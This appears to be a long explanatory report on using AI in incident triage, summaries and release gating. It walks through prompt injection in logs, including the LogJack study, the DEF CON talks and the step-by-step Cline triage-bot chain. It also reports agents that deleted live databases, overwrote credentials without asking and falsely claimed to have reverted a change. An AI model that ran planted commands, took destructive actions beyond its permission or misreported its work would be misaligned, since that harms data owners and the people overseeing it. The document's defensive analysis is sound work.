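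Fixed answers cut the average attack success rate from 27% with no defence to 12%, but these averages include two kinds of text that almost never worked. For the two kinds that did work, fixed answers cut the average from about 50% to 24%, and the phrase filter did just as well, at 23%. An attacker would choose the texts that work, so these figures are closer to the risk a team faces.

### Why a search for "benign" fails

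A program that sends every "benign" verdict to a person can catch manipulated labels, because an attack on a label succeeds only by producing that word, but it would miss most manipulated summaries. With no defence, the two effective kinds of injected text altered about 174 of 240 summaries, and only about 8 of those carried an explicit benign label. The rest left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act.

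The shop's handover note also had an omitted fact and a softened judgement, but here an attacker caused them deliberately. The ineffective orders, which serve as a rough control, altered at most 7% of undefended summaries, so the model seldom left out an attack without effective planted text.

The count of explicit labels may be too low. Pandey and Bhujang count none for one kind of planted text, but they print an altered summary of that kind which describes an obvious attack on a database as routine traffic "classified as benign". A plain word search might therefore catch more than 8 of the 174, though it would still miss any summary that leaves the attack out.

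The study has other limits. A program generated the log entries from templates, and real logs contain truncated lines and odd formatting that could help or hinder an attacker. The model summarised one entry at a time, whereas an incident summary usually covers many, and other entries might contradict the planted text. Pandey and Bhujang treat the results as a snapshot of one model. They also included 80 harmless entries per condition to expose any defence that flags everything as malicious, but their results tables give only the success of attacks, so a reader can't tell how many false alarms each defence would cause.

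### Alerts that nobody sees again

Speakers at DEF CON 34, a hacking conference held in Las Vegas in August 2026, presented related work on newer systems. In *The Weight of Evidence*, Wilson describes a triage agent built at Microsoft for testing. She altered only one piece of evidence in each trial. One attacker-controlled field could change the agent's verdict, while its reasoning stayed coherent and looked like good work.

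Seymour, in *Poisoning the SOC*, tested which fields make it into a real company's log system and can influence the agents that read them. The possible effects he lists include hidden detections, decoy investigations and attacks that stop the agent from reaching any conclusion. SC Media reports on a third presentation, in which planted error logs led agents to make harmful changes. Neither Wilson's nor Seymour's abstract gives a success rate, so their work supports the mechanism Pandey and Bhujang found but doesn't measure how often it works on current models.

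Wilson argues that teams should first watch for alerts that the agent closes without telling anyone. An analyst will review a wrongly escalated alert and correct the mistake, losing only some time, but no one reviews an alert that the agent wrongly closes. A team that judges its agent by the escalated alerts will therefore see only the less harmful errors.

People who check a random sample of closed alerts need a large sample to catch rare errors. Suppose the agent closes 1,000 alerts a week and 10 of them are real attacks. An analyst who checks 50 has a 40% chance of finding at least one. She would have to check about 260 for a 95% chance. Sampling more heavily from alerts whose evidence includes text from outsiders would make better use of her time, since an attacker needs such text to influence the verdict.

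### A summary that readers can check

Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the specific fields behind any benign judgement. They would also forbid it to recommend inaction unless the evidence is explicit and a program can check it. The same rules suit outages. A safer handover note for the shop could look like this:

```
Happened     Calls from checkout to payment timed out        15:00
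Done         Payment restarted, checkout recovered           15:20
Still open   Payment memory rose from 11% to 16%             15:20, 15:40
Cause        Not confirmed. Suspected: this morning's release 15:45
Decision     No new payment releases until cause is known    15:50
Missing      Trace search for 14:30 to 15:00 failed
Action       Needed: payment memory is still rising
```

Each timestamp on the right links to an entry in the record. Ordinary code can check that the entry exists and contains the figures in the line, which would have exposed the invented database alert. The code can also copy decisions and words such as "not confirmed" directly from the record, so the model can't weaken a decision or present an unconfirmed claim as confirmed.

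Fixed headings make some omissions easier to notice because they leave a blank. If the model had left out the memory readings, the "Still open" line would have been empty and the evening engineer might have asked why. Code can also list important entries that the summary doesn't cite. For a record of five entries, it could list every uncited one. A long incident needs rules for what counts as important, such as any decision, any customer complaint and any metric that keeps changing after a repair. The summary can still omit a fact that fits none of these rules without the code flagging it.

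The "Missing" line comes from the tool's log of its own searches, so a failed search can't pass for one that found no problem.

The model can propose "no action needed", but only code should be able to release that verdict, after checking a set of conditions. For the shop, the conditions might be that checkout has stayed within its time limit for an hour, that the payment service's memory use has stopped rising, and that no decision in the record is still open. The memory condition fails at 15:40, and it would also fail if the readings were missing. The evidence must also come from fields that outsiders can't write to, or an attacker could supply both the verdict and the evidence for it.

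For important decisions, someone still has to check that the cited entry supports the sentence. But reading one linked entry takes seconds, and the engineer no longer has to search the whole record to learn that memory is filling up.

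## Deciding whether to release, hold or roll back

The shop's team stopped payment releases because something had already broken. Most release decisions come earlier, when a change looks fine but might still cause trouble. A large company makes too many of these decisions for one team, so some companies have a model score every diff for risk and hold back the highest-scoring ones.

### From a diff to a risk score

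*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how a risk score lets Meta hold back only the riskier code changes. The company used to suspend releases during holidays and major sales, when few engineers were available to repair a failure and many customers would notice one.

Meta's baseline is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method. It combines about a dozen facts about a diff:

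z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

risk score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each *x* is one fact, such as the number of files changed, the author's experience, or whether an earlier severe fault came from the same file. Each *b* is a weight estimated from past diffs. The second line turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. This method does not use the code itself, so it can flag a diff that only adds comments if an earlier diff to the same file caused a fault, and it can miss a dangerous pattern in a file with no earlier faults.

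A language model can read a diff's code to score its risk. Abreu and colleagues gave their models the title, test plan and changed lines of past diffs, each followed by a 1 if the diff had caused a severe fault and a 0 if it had not. A new diff's risk score is the probability that the model assigns to a 1. They decided against asking a model to write a score because such scores may not be comparable between diffs.

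Severe faults are so rare that the researchers adjusted the training data to have only five harmless diffs for each harmful one, so the score is not the chance of a fault. The later test data had about 593 harmless diffs for each harmful one. A model that had learned the training mix perfectly would give a score of 0.5 to a diff whose real chance of causing a fault was about 0.8%. This doesn't matter for ranking diffs, but someone who read 0.5 as an even chance would greatly overestimate the risk.

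Meta turns the ranking into a release gate by choosing what share of diffs to hold. It holds the riskiest 5% at weekends, 10% at times of medium concern, and 50% in periods such as Black Friday. Anyone whose diff is held can revise it to lower its score, wait until the period ends, or ask a manager for an exception.

### What Meta's gate would have caught

Abreu and colleagues tested the models on 181,052 diffs from July to early October 2023, of which 305 had caused a severe fault. The table shows the share of those 305 that each gate would have held back:

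| Model | Holding 5% | Holding 10% | Holding 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Logistic regression (baseline) | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| StarBERT, an older type of language model | 11.5% | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, not fine-tuned on faults | 10.8% | 18.0% | 69.2% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, fine-tuned on faults | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, not fine-tuned on faults | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
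| iDiffLlama-13B, fine-tuned on faults | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

The two generative models beat the baseline only after fine-tuning on Meta's own record of faults, and even then the larger one fell slightly behind it at the 50% gate. The smaller model did better, probably because Meta had also trained it on past diffs, not just finished code. At the 10% gate, it would have held 129 harmful diffs, compared with 85 for the baseline. It kept most of this lead in another part of Meta that had 160 severe faults. At the same gate, it caught 39.4% of those faults, compared with 26.3% for the regression model in use there.

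These results come from old diffs, so they measure how many harmful changes the gate would have held, not how many outages it would have prevented. If a developer waits until Monday and then releases the same diff, the outage still happens, but on a day when more engineers are at work. Both models are also outdated, since they are based on a 2023 model and Meta's more recent work uses a larger one.

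### What "low risk" means

Suppose a team has 1,000 changes, of which 10 would cause a severe fault, and its gate performs like Meta's baseline:

| Changes held | Harmful, held | Harmless, held | Harmful, passed | Chance that a passed change is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 2 | 48 | 8 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 3 | 97 | 7 | 0.8% |
| 500 | 8 | 492 | 2 | 0.3% |

If the team holds back 100 of 1,000 changes, it catches about 3 of the 10 harmful ones. About 97 of the held changes are harmless, and about 7 harmful ones pass. The chance that a change causes a severe fault is therefore about 0.8% among the 900 that pass, compared with 1% among all changes. A tool may label those 900 "low risk", but they are only slightly safer than average, and most of them are safe because 99% of all changes were harmless to begin with.

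At Meta, the share of harmful diffs was 0.17%, about a sixth of the share in this example. Even with the best model, only one in 140 diffs held at the 10% gate would have caused a severe fault. Developers who see that many false alarms may stop taking the gate seriously.

The label can do more damage once an outage has begun. Suppose an engineer thinks there is an even chance that the payment release is at fault, then sees that the gate had labelled it low risk. In the example, 72% of harmful changes get that label, as do 90% of harmless ones. Under the odds formula for checking a diagnosis, the label multiplies the odds by 0.72/0.90, or 0.8, so her estimate should fall only from 50% to 44%. An agent that ruled out the release because of the label could be discarding the true cause on very weak evidence. A team could avoid some of this by replacing "low risk" with the measured rate, such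 as "about 8 in 1,000 changes with this label cause a severe fault".

### Highlighting lines instead of writing reasons

When a diff is held, Meta's review page may show the developer that her test plan is too short or that earlier faults came from the same folder. The only explanation it gives for the language model's part of the score is that the model predicts high risk from the diff's content.

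The model could write out its reasons, but Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* because the model may invent them. In the shop, a model might correctly flag the payment diff but wrongly explain that it "removes the time limit on card requests". The developer would find the time limit intact and perhaps dismiss the warning too.

Their method instead highlights parts of the diff using *attention weights*, numbers inside a language model that set how much each piece of the input contributes to a step of the calculation. When the model outputs 0 or 1, the method averages the weights for the diff into a score for each line. It then scores each *hunk*, a continuous block of changes, by adding up its 20 highest line scores, and highlights the top two hunks. It ignores test files, which rarely cause an outage.

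To test this, engineers at Meta marked the lines responsible for past outages. The top two hunks included at least one of those lines in 53.85% of the diffs and made up 26.28% of the changed lines on average. The top 30 single lines included a marked line just as often, with slightly less to read, but Liu and colleagues prefer hunks because single lines are hard to understand without the code around them.

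This is modest evidence. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of 1/26, which suggests that the test used 26 diffs or a small multiple of that. If it used 26 diffs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%. Adding up the highest line scores also favours long hunks, which are more likely to contain any given line. The paper doesn't compare the method with highlighting the two longest hunks. Every diff in the test had caused an outage, but almost every diff that a gate holds is harmless.

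Developers who tried the highlights sent 55 pieces of feedback, 48 of them negative. They complained about highlights on test files, automatically generated code and routine passages. The sample is small and self-selected, and Liu and colleagues use it mainly to find faults in the tool. One fault is inherent in the method, because a high attention weight can also fall on a line that lowered the model's estimate of the diff's risk. Highlighting can therefore direct a reviewer to the wrong line, although it can't invent one.

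### The Prime Video study

*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem at Amazon's Prime Video, which blocks all releases during live sport. The paper reports an average recall (the share of risky changes that the method flags) of 0.83 and an average F1 of 0.81.

XGBoost, rather than a language model, made the predictions behind these figures. It combines many small decision trees. Its inputs were properties of each change measured by Claude Sonnet 3.7, such as how deeply the instructions are nested, and counts of coding-style breaches from separate programs. The averages cover two datasets. One has 2,980 commits from Prime Video, of which 149 had caused an incident. The other has 22,300 commits from public Apache projects, of which 1,115 had introduced a bug. XGBoost's F1 was 0.846 on the Prime Video commits and 0.771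 on the Apache commits.

The researchers also asked Claude models directly whether a change was risky. The published rates for Prime Video imply roughly these counts:

| Method | Risky commits flagged, of 149 | Safe commits flagged, of 2,831 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 117 | 9 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | 30 | 226 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, no examples | 96 | 1,002 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, six examples | 116 | 623 | 0.26 |

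Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught as many risky commits as XGBoost but raised about 70 times as many false alarms. Both Claude models had F1 scores at least as high as the logistic regression's but far lower than XGBoost's. A team that pastes a diff into a general-purpose model and asks whether the change is risky can therefore expect many false alarms, although models newer than Sonnet 4.5 may do better.

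XGBoost's F1 fell to 0.565 when it used only the size of the change, such as lines added and deleted, compared with 0.809 when it used only measures of the code's structure. The shop's payment diff was short, so a gate based on size would probably have let it through.

XGBoost's results look almost too good compared with those of the logistic regression, and the test may have overstated them. The 149 risky commits came from only 100 code reviews, so some reviews must have supplied more than one. Kurup and colleagues divided the data into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, without separating older commits from newer ones. Unless they kept each review's commits together, XGBoost may have been tested on commits nearly identical to ones it was trained on. They plan to test on later data and to run the system alongside live events without letting it affect releases.

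Precision, the share of flagged commits that are actually risky, also depends on how common risky commits are. They made up 5% of commits here, about thirty times the rate at Meta. If XGBoost flagged the same proportions of risky and safe commits at Meta's rate, its precision would fall from 93% to about 29%. A team should therefore measure precision on its own releases before relying on the published figure.

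### The cost of each wrong decision

A gate with many false alarms can still be worthwhile if outages cost far more than delays. Suppose an outage costs the web shop $10,000 an hour, and a faulty release takes two hours to find and undo. Holding a change for a day costs $200 in extra work. For an urgent security fix, a day's delay also brings a 1% chance of a break-in that would cost $500,000. Undoing a sound release in the middle of an outage wastes $1,000 of work. Each cost in the table is the extra cost compared with the right decision:

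| Decision | Faulty, but the team lets it run | Sound, but the team holds or undoes it | Hold or undo if the chance of a fault is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a new feature | $20,000 | $200 | 1% |
| Release an urgent security fix | $20,000 | $5,200 | 21% |
| Keep a recent release during an outage | $10,000 (one more hour) | $1,000 | 9% |

The last column is h / (f + h), where *f* is the first cost and *h* is the second. This formula assumes that holding a faulty change leads someone to find the fault.

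By this calculation, the team in the earlier example should hold 500 new features rather than 100, because the extra 400 have an average risk of 1.4%. At Meta's rate of severe faults, even the riskiest 5% would have an average risk of only about 0.6% with the baseline model. No gate would be worth its cost at these prices, although Meta's outages presumably cost far more than the shop's.

The third row shows why a team may reasonably roll back before it is sure. A diagnosis with a 25% chance of being right would justify rolling back, since the chance needed is 9%. But if the release also contained a security fix, rolling back by mistake might cost $5,000 more. The team should then want at least a 38% chance that the diagnosis is right, so 25% would not be enough.

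Security fixes have made it harder to decide whether to release or hold. Microsoft's monthly release for November 2026 fixed 1,235 vulnerabilities, up from 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). The article attributes much of the general rise to flaws found by AI. Releasing a fix untested may break the system, but waiting for full tests leaves it exposed to a flaw that attackers may exploit within days. The director of national intelligence attributed a November 2026 outage of the National Security Agency's classified network to a software patch. A software executive told Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, that the person who approves such a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects.

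Nobody can fill in the table precisely for a real system, and the chance that someone will exploit a particular vulnerability is the hardest entry to estimate. Even a rough version helps a team notice that a new button and a security fix need different thresholds.

### How earlier errors reach the decision

The decision also depends on diagnoses, summaries and old incident reviews. If the shop's team believes that a burst of traffic overloaded the payment service, it will probably keep the release and add more copies of the service. Each new copy runs the faulty version and fills its memory in about six hours, so the attempted repair spreads the fault. A team can also mistakenly roll back a release that didn't cause the problem. If the card company had changed its currency codes, rolling back the payment service would not have restored any orders, and customers would have lost any improvements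 in the new version.

Wrong root causes from generative AI seem to be common, though nobody has measured how often they lead to a wrong release decision. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large companies, run by Undo, which sells debugging tools. Of these leaders, 93% said that an AI hallucination had led to a wrong root cause. This is the share of leaders who have seen it happen, not the share of diagnoses that were wrong.

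The most recent change isn't always the one to roll back. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed for almost 24 hours. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that day: servers offline for maintenance, extra traffic from Teams, and the North American peak. An agent could have presented any of these as the root cause, but the service can normally cope with all three together. A fix that Microsoft began to release in July had introduced the underlying defect, which did no visible harm for over three months.

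Microsoft's tests missed the defect because they used different traffic and less powerful machines, and its usual rollback tools couldn't quickly reverse such an old change, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* reports that three hours into the outage, engineers established that a traffic spike was not the problem. They took another 12 hours to reverse the faulty change on part of the system. Microsoft ruled out AI tools as a cause, but a diagnostic agent that searched only the past day's changes would have missed this defect.

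A softened summary affects the next release. Suppose a developer at the shop submits another payment diff on the evening after the outage. The approver finds only a general caution about payment releases in the handover note, sees a "low risk" label and lets the diff through. If checkout fails again at 21:20, the team has two suspect releases instead of one, and rolling back only the newer one may not fix the problem.

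A wrongly blamed change can also distort the risk score. Suppose the incident review blames a diff to checkout's retry setting. In the training data, the harmless retry diff is then wrongly labelled 1 and the faulty payment diff 0. Meta's regression also counts earlier severe faults in the same file or folder, so in a similar system, later changes to checkout would score too high and later changes to payment too low. Another payment change that stores records without a limit would then be more likely to pass the gate.

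Examples of harmful changes are so scarce that a few errors matter. Prime Video had 149, so if 15 of those changes were wrongly blamed, about a tenth of the examples would be wrong. At Meta, experts establish the cause of each severe fault by hand, while nearly all published work relies on noisier estimates, according to Abreu and colleagues. At Prime Video, Claude Sonnet 3.7 extracted the blamed commits from incident reports that engineers had written, and experts then checked the links. If a tool with Diviner's 45% accuracy wrote such reports and nobody corrected them, more than half of the blamed changes could be wrong.

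Even when reviews are accurate, a simple record of outages can mislabel diffs. If a gate holds a faulty diff and the developer repairs it, no outage follows, so the record will list the original diff as harmless. Training the model on that record would teach it to let similar diffs pass. A team can prevent this by recording which held diffs turned out to contain a serious fault.

During the shop's next slowdown, the agent may also retrieve the false review as a precedent and advise against a rollback. The review should therefore state how the team confirmed the cause, and tools should use only confirmed causes as precedents or training labels.

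### What Amazon has confirmed

In March 2026, several failures hit Amazon's shopping site within about a week. Amazon said in a statement that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It didn't say what the advice was or which of the failures resulted from it.

Amazon denies that AI caused the incident. It blames a user error and systems that let the error spread further than it should have. The tool could still have played a role, since bad advice can start a failure and weak safeguards can enlarge it. Amazon also says that none of the incidents involved code written by AI. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) and other press reports describe a wider pattern, but they rely on internal documents that Amazon disputes, so only one incident involving bad advice is confirmed.

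The evidence in the other widely reported case is weaker still. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times claimed that Amazon's AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at its cloud division. In its reply, Amazon confirms only a brief interruption in December 2025, which affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions. It blames a role with the wrong access permissions and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It is unclear from the reply whether an AI tool made the change. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to running systems, a release gate that depends on people rather than a score.

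People linked some outages to AI without evidence. The day after Microsoft's failure in November 2026, a communications fault halted flight departures across the United States. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* reports that the head of the Federal Aviation Administration found no sign of an AI-related cause.

### The Cline release

Planted text can also open a way into the release process without anyone approving a bad change. Cline makes a coding agent that developers can install from npm, a public registry of software packages. In December 2025, the company set up a model to triage the problem reports, or *issues*, that users submit on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit one, and the model could run shell commands. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, gives Cline's own account of how an attacker could get from there to a release:

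1. The attacker submits an issue whose title contains instructions, and the model runs them as commands.
2. The commands fill a shared store of temporary files, which pushes out the genuine files, and put altered ones in their place.
3. The nightly release program uses the same store. It loads the altered files and runs the attacker's code.
4. That program can read the passwords and tokens that Cline uses to publish software, so the attacker's code can read them too.

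The triage model had no permission to change Cline's source code. The shared store connected it to a program with much greater access.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, but Cline didn't act on it until he published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the triage program within 30 minutes and began to replace its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token. The team believed it had succeeded because a management page showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one.

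On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. That version stayed up for about eight hours. The only changes were a new version number and an instruction to install another program, OpenClaw, which Cline describes as legitimate and harmless. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* attributes the release to an unknown actor and includes Khan's statement that he had tested the weakness only on a copy of Cline's project. Rizwan's account doesn't identify the issue that carried the planted text.

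A risk score would not have stopped this release, because the attacker published straight to npm without changing Cline's source code, which left no diff to score. Cline now ties every published version to a source commit and a run of its release program, so a package without that record stands out. It has also stopped using long-lived npm tokens, removed shared temporary files from every program that handles publishing credentials, and begun to test whether revoked tokens have stopped working. Any future AI triage will be able to read issues but not run commands.

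## Letting the tool carry out the fix

An engineer can reject a bad recommendation, but an agent that runs commands may act before anyone reads its report. A wrong diagnosis can then cause a second incident, and text that an attacker planted in a log can lead the agent to run a command on the company's machines.

An agent's attempted fix can start a second incident. In *Incident Report*, a complaint about the software hosting company Railway, murphycrews says that a service kept failing at start-up. Railway's agent could see that the service had storage settings but couldn't read the secret values, and it concluded that the storage was missing. It created a new, empty storage area, overwrote the old credentials and deployed the service without asking. The service still failed, and the agent couldn't recover the old credentials. This is one user's unconfirmed account, but agents that only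 diagnose also treat data they can't see as data that don't exist.

### Which actions a team can undo

Bilal and colleagues define each level of autonomy by three lists:

A = (R, W, G)

R contains the tools that only read, W contains the tools that change something, and G contains the gates, which are checks the agent can't bypass, such as a policy test or a person's approval. The scheme also separates permission to draft a change from permission to apply it. But W can include both restarts and database deletions, which a team needs to treat very differently.

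Suppose the web shop's agent can act at once or wait ten minutes for the engineer, who would refuse any wrong repair. If a wrong action costs *c* minutes, acting at once is worthwhile only if the chance that the repair is right exceeds c / (10 + c). The costs here are invented:

| Action | How to undo it | Cost if wrong | Chance of being right needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a log | Nothing to undo | None | Any |
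| Restart one copy of a service | It comes back, but without the contents of its memory | 2 minutes | 17% |
| Roll back a release | Release the new version again | 20 minutes | 67% |
| Overwrite a password | Restore the old one, if someone kept it | 2 hours | 92% |
| Delete the order database | Restore a backup, if one exists | 2 days | 99.7% |

The better diagnostic tools are right in at most about half of cases. Given the consequences of a wrong fix, the agent should restart a service on its own but wait for the engineer's approval before changing anything else.

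Backups can't undo a leak, and revoking the access an agent gave to an outsider doesn't remove the data the outsider has already copied. Even a read-only tool can expose passwords. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits in which agents mishandled files. Leaked secrets made up 17% of them, deletions 39% and harmful writes 44%.

### The LogJack test

*LogJack*, an April 2026 study by Harsh Shah, measures how often agents carry out commands planted in cloud logs. Shah works at Amazon but did the study independently. He wrote 42 test entries that imitate service logs, error reports, build output and records of account activity, and stored them among realistic records on Amazon's cloud. Ten are harmless controls. The other 32 each contain a command, presented as a repair, that would widen someone's access, copy data out, change settings or create new resources.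 Six of these commands would run an outsider's program.

Some entries openly order the model to override its instructions. Others imitate a company's own repair procedures, with invented reference numbers. Still others split the command across several lines.

Each agent had three tools for reading and two for running commands. The test software intercepted every command instead of running it and ended the run at the first dangerous one. Shah tested eight models under three instructions. The first invited the agent to investigate and fix problems, the second told it to report its findings without fixing anything, and the third told it to carry out any fix it identified. Shah ran each model on each entry five times under each instruction, for 5,040 runs in all.

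The table shows results under the first instruction, except in the third column. A run counts in the second column only if the agent's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Same, when told not to fix anything | Ran any dangerous command | Same, on harmless entries | Noticed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% | 0% |
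| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 72% |

Telling the agent not to fix anything worked almost perfectly for seven models, but Llama still executed the planted command in 48 of 160 runs. An instruction is only more text in the model's input, and text in the log can override it. If Shah had removed the two command tools instead, every figure in the third column would have been zero.

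Telling agents to carry out fixes made little difference overall. On the six entries whose commands would run an outsider's program, the eight models complied in 108 of 240 runs under the first instruction and 114 under the third. When told not to fix anything, they complied in 8. Neither Claude model ran any of these six commands.

Whether a model followed a planted log entry depended heavily on the entry's wording. GPT-4o did not follow one openly hostile entry in any of five runs, but it followed another, which cited an invented procedure, in all five. Devstral's output justified one planted command on the grounds that the logs documented it as the resolution.

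Those matching results also suggest that repeated runs on the same entry add little new information. The paper treats all 160 runs per model as independent when calculating margins of error, which gives an upper limit of 2.3% for Sonnet's true rate. If the five runs on each entry always agreed, the effective sample size would be 32, and the limit would be about 11%.

The study has other weaknesses. Shah worked alone and wrote every entry by hand, so the entries reflect one person's idea of an attack. He identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns and didn't check how often the patterns were wrong. He tested no production agents, and his own agents could run any command, which many production agents can't. All eight models are at least several months old. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing these models under the same conditions than for estimating the risk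 to a real company.

### When the model notices the attack

Sonnet detected the attack in 115 of 160 runs and never ran the planted command, but it ran a different dangerous command in 31. Shah concludes that detecting an attack and resisting it are separate abilities. The totals alone don't prove this, because all 31 could be among the 45 runs in which Sonnet did not detect the attack. The same could be true of Opus.

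One of Gemini's runs is clearer evidence. Gemini identified an entry as suspicious and removed the outside address that the entry's command would have sent data to. It then ran the rest of the command, which would have changed a live setting if the test software had not intercepted it. Gemini treated the entry as a sound repair with a bad part, although the attacker had written the whole repair.

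An agent can also reject the planted command but believe the error report around it, then investigate or repair the supposed fault with its own commands. This may explain Sonnet's results, since Sonnet ran no dangerous commands on the harmless entries. Opus ran them about as often on harmless entries as on planted ones, so many of its dangerous commands may have been unrelated to the attack.

An agent that detects planted text should therefore stop and pass the incident to a person. If it continues, it may base its next command on other false information the same attacker planted.

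### Dangerous commands without an attacker

Llama ran dangerous commands in 22 of 50 runs on the harmless entries. Some of those entries were reports of solved incidents, which Shah included to see whether a model would repeat the repairs they listed. In the shop, last month's incident review might record that an engineer emptied a queue of duplicate orders. An agent that read this as an instruction could empty the queue again and lose today's genuine orders.

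The 44% is a rough figure because there were only ten harmless entries. No model ran a dangerous command on these entries when told not to fix anything.

Coding agents also make changes that nobody requested. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that in up to 53% of runs on system tasks, agents altered an environment they should have left alone, for example by installing software. In up to 79%, they left behind unrequested files. Many of these changes would do little harm, but a test that checks only whether the agent finished its task won't reveal them.

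*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) draws on users' complaints about coding tools. From 16,586 GitHub reports, the researchers confirmed 547 failures during ordinary use. They rated 326 of these as high or critical in severity, and 170 involved data loss. Over 65% happened during bug fixing or during setup and configuration, which resemble incident repair. Complaints can't show how often agents fail, because users rarely report successful runs.

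In one of the complaints, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code without changing existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then claimed to have undone the change when it hadn't. A team should therefore use ordinary code to compare the system with its earlier state, instead of accepting an agent's report that it has reversed a mistake.

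### Why detectors missed the planted text

Several companies offer detectors that scan text for injected instructions. Shah ran them alongside the agents without letting them block anything, so their mistakes didn't affect the other results. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged one of the 32 planted entries, an explicit order to override the system. Google's Model Armor flagged none. An open-source detector from ProtectAI flagged one and raised a false alarm on a harmless entry. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail doesn't inspect what tools return, so it never examined the log text.

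The detectors did flag the same planted text when Shah presented it without the log format. He suggests they have learned to recognise direct orders, such as one to ignore earlier instructions. In a log, the planted text appears among timestamps, service names and error messages, where advice on repairs looks normal.

This is plausible, but length could also matter. A short planted passage is only a small part of a long log entry, and the ordinary text around it may dilute the signal. Shah could have told the two explanations apart by placing the same passage in equally long text that wasn't a log.

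A team could try scanning each piece of customer-written text separately before it goes into the log entry. Shah didn't test this, and attackers would adapt. In earlier research he cites, attackers who adapted got past all eight defences tested. Replacing customers' text with labels, as AIOpsShield does, avoids this problem.

### Damage to running systems

For Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, the task was to separate real damage from demonstrations. Their registry contains 487 records of events involving AI agents and similar systems:

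| Type of record | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness that someone reported to the supplier | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Failures without an attacker account for nearly as many harmful records as attacks do, but all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a widely used security test, involve an attacker. A company that relied only on such a test would not learn whether its agent might delete the wrong database by mistake. Kumar and colleagues warn that the registry can't provide failure rates, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident or how many failures went unreported.

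In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Nobody was supposed to change the live system because it was under a freeze, but the agent evidently still could.

A case from April 2026 is better documented because the hosting company confirmed it. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, using Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, when it hit a credentials problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database. Some rental companies then couldn't find records for customers who had come to collect their cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every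 principle I was given'*.

Railway hosted the database. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token on the user's machine. The token gave it control of the customer's whole account. Railway's website would have delayed the deletion by 48 hours, but the agent used an older interface that deleted the volume immediately. The deletion also made the backups appear to be gone.

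Early reports, such as Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, described a permanent loss of recent data. Railway later recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware also reports. Railway had kept disaster backups at another site.

When the PocketOS team questioned the agent, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes this reply as a detailed analysis of the failure. But the agent wrote it afterwards, and a model can produce a false reason for its own action as easily as a false cause for an outage. Railway's access records are better evidence of what happened, though they can't show why the agent made the deletion.

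Similar cases have followed. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent using Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data.

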